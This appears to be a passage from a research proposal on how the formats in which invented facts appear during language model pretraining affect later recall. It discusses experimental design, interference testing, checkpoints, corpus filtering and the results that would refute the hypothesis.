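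This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, far more than the 10,000 tokens per fact in the proposed format experiment. The figures aren't directly comparable because each text contained many details and the questions were very specific. Bordt and Pawelczyk also note that paraphrases from a small language model may be less informative than natural text. Still, the difference is another reason to run a pilot. Their algorithm could help choose the number of exposures in that pilot, but it shouldn't run during the main experiment, because it would give extra text to the conditions that were harder to learn and hide the difference between them.

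For the benchmark experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions with their correct answers into the training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and left out 10,000 other questions. By the end of training, accuracy was about one percentage point higher on questions inserted four times than on the unseen questions, and 19 points higher on those inserted 144 times. The test used the same question layout as the training text, so these figures measure memory within a single format.

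Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another group of questions only early in training, between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens. Most of the benefit had disappeared by the end of training. It remained statistically significant for 144 copies and for four, but not for the numbers in between. They suspect this odd pattern arose because the groups of questions differed in difficulty. A format experiment should therefore spread its exposures evenly over the run and test each group of facts on a model that never saw them.

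### Testing for interference

Running several experiments together is a problem if one changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 runs, so they developed a cheaper test:

1. Take a partly trained model and continue training for 100 steps, with about 1% of the text replaced by data from one experiment.
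2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
3. Repeat this for each experiment and then for all of them together.

They also trained a model for 2,000 steps without any changes to see how much the outcomes normally vary.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's test could detect interference where they expected it. Training on the answers to one set of school science questions raised accuracy on a related, harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between their own experiments, and tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results. They had to leave the experiment with removed passages out of the test, because withholding text for 100 steps can't undo earlier exposure. A test this short could also miss interference that builds up slowly.

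The six conditions in a format experiment are much more likely to interfere with one another, since they all involve recalling similar facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's varied celebrity biographies and Zhou and Zhang's rewritten sequences both helped models recall other items that lacked this variety. Similarly, facts that appear in all five formats might teach the model to recall the one-format facts in any format. The one-format condition would then look harmless, even though it would cause failures in a corpus without the five-format facts.

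Researchers should therefore also train some models on the one-format facts alone. If held-out recall is poor in these models but good in the shared run, the other facts are helping. Wei and colleagues did a similar check by training three models, each with only one category of the inserted texts in its training data. The results closely matched those of the combined model.

### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

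Researchers can further reduce the compute needed by starting from a checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model. Lee and colleagues did this and added their documents to 100 batches, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk's full run took 100,000 steps, or 15 days on eight H100 GPUs.

A pretrained checkpoint has already been trained on many subjects in several formats, and it may have learned to retrieve facts regardless of the surrounding text. An experiment that starts from a checkpoint can show how an already trained model stores new facts, but not whether a different pretraining corpus would have led it to retrieve facts differently.

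When a text appears in training also affects how well a model recalls it. Wei and colleagues' models forgot early texts and retained texts from the last quarter of training better than texts spread over the whole run. Facts added to a late checkpoint may therefore seem easier to recall than most facts from pretraining. Researchers who start from a checkpoint should train on ordinary text for a while after adding the facts, so that some of this temporary gain fades before testing.

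Pretraining a model from scratch gives researchers control over its whole training history, but inserting invented facts changes only 0.05% of the corpus. The rest still contains famous facts in many formats, and it probably has far more influence on how the model learns to retrieve facts. To test whether the mix of formats in a corpus shapes recall in general, researchers would have to vary the formats across the whole corpus.

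### Controlling the rest of the corpus

One way to control the pretraining data is to use very simple text. *LECAT* (2026) describes a 68-million-parameter model trained from scratch on children's stories, plus texts about invented categories such as "valins", who are poor. This removes most of the variety of web data, but children's stories are too uniform to represent the formats in a normal corpus.

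In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a larger corpus with known limits by filtering educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American elementary schools. The filters removed pages with too many difficult words, pages that classifiers placed above fifth grade, advanced mathematical notation, and terms typical of later grades. On reference texts with known grade levels, the filters kept about 35% of the elementary material and none of the more advanced material.

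They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on this corpus and a matched model on unfiltered pages. The first model did well on elementary questions but much worse on advanced ones. Versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters performed almost identically on eighth-grade mathematics, all at the bottom of the scale. Further training on advanced problems helped only modestly. Filtering can therefore create lasting gaps in a model's abilities, at least at this size.

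LittleLearner restricts content but not format, so it can't test the hypothesis in its current form. Researchers could adapt its method by using Wettig and colleagues' topic and format classifiers to remove, for example, all forum posts about chemistry, while keeping forum posts on other subjects and chemistry texts in other formats. This would hold out a large combination of topic and format from natural text.

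Unlike random insertion, filtering can change more than intended. For example, the elementary passages that Li and colleagues' filters removed were longer and used more complex words than those they kept. A control corpus should therefore lose an equal amount of chemistry text of similar length and difficulty, spread over all formats.

It's also hard to remove content completely. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model could still complete most of the passages removed from its training data because many were software licences and other standard text, which presumably survived in slightly different versions. A forum post about cooking can explain a chemical reaction, so researchers would have to search the remaining text for leaks. They could also include invented facts in the same models' training data for a cleaner comparison.

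### Results that would refute the hypothesis

If the model recalls one-format facts equally well in their training format and in held-out formats, even when no better-documented facts are present, then format is not part of what triggers the answer, at least in that setup. A difference that isn't statistically significant wouldn't be enough to show this, because a small experiment could easily miss a real effect. The range of plausible differences would need to exclude any large enough to matter. With five runs and the variation assumed above, that range would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would rule out a 5-point effect.

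Poor recall in held-out formats is not enough to confirm the hypothesis either. If recall did not improve as the number of formats per fact rose from one to four, a lack of formats would be the wrong explanation. If 100 wordings in one format worked as well as 100 wordings spread over four, any benefit would come from varied wording rather than varied formats. If the gap between trained and held-out formats disappeared with better scoring, or remained just as large when the prompt supplied the fact, the model's memory would not be the cause. Researchers should commit to these comparisons in advance, since six conditions and five formats give them many chances to find a pattern by accident. They should also report how many facts the model recalls in every format, as pass^4 does for questions.

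A clear positive result would show that uneven pairings can cause format-specific recall, but not how often they do so in existing models. That frequency also depends on how many real facts appear in only one or two formats, which nobody has counted.

A result from a model with a few billion parameters also cannot establish whether frontier models, the most capable ones available, would behave the same way. Larger models may need less help from the training text. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained existing models on mathematical problems, accuracy on the simplest ones rose by 45.4 points at 1 billion parameters, 18.2 at 7 billion and 7.6 at 13 billion, because the larger models could already solve most of them. A format effect might shrink in the same way if larger models already recall facts more flexibly. However, Gaber and colleagues found no improvement with size between their two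 copies of English.

Repeating the experiment at three or four sizes would show the direction of the trend, but not whether it continues in much larger models. Frontier models also go through extensive training after pretraining, and many reason before they answer. Reasoning helped Calderon and colleagues' models recover facts that they couldn't recall directly. The companies that train frontier models could test them with much less guesswork. The 96 million tokens of invented facts would make up less than 0.0005% of a 20-trillion-token training run.
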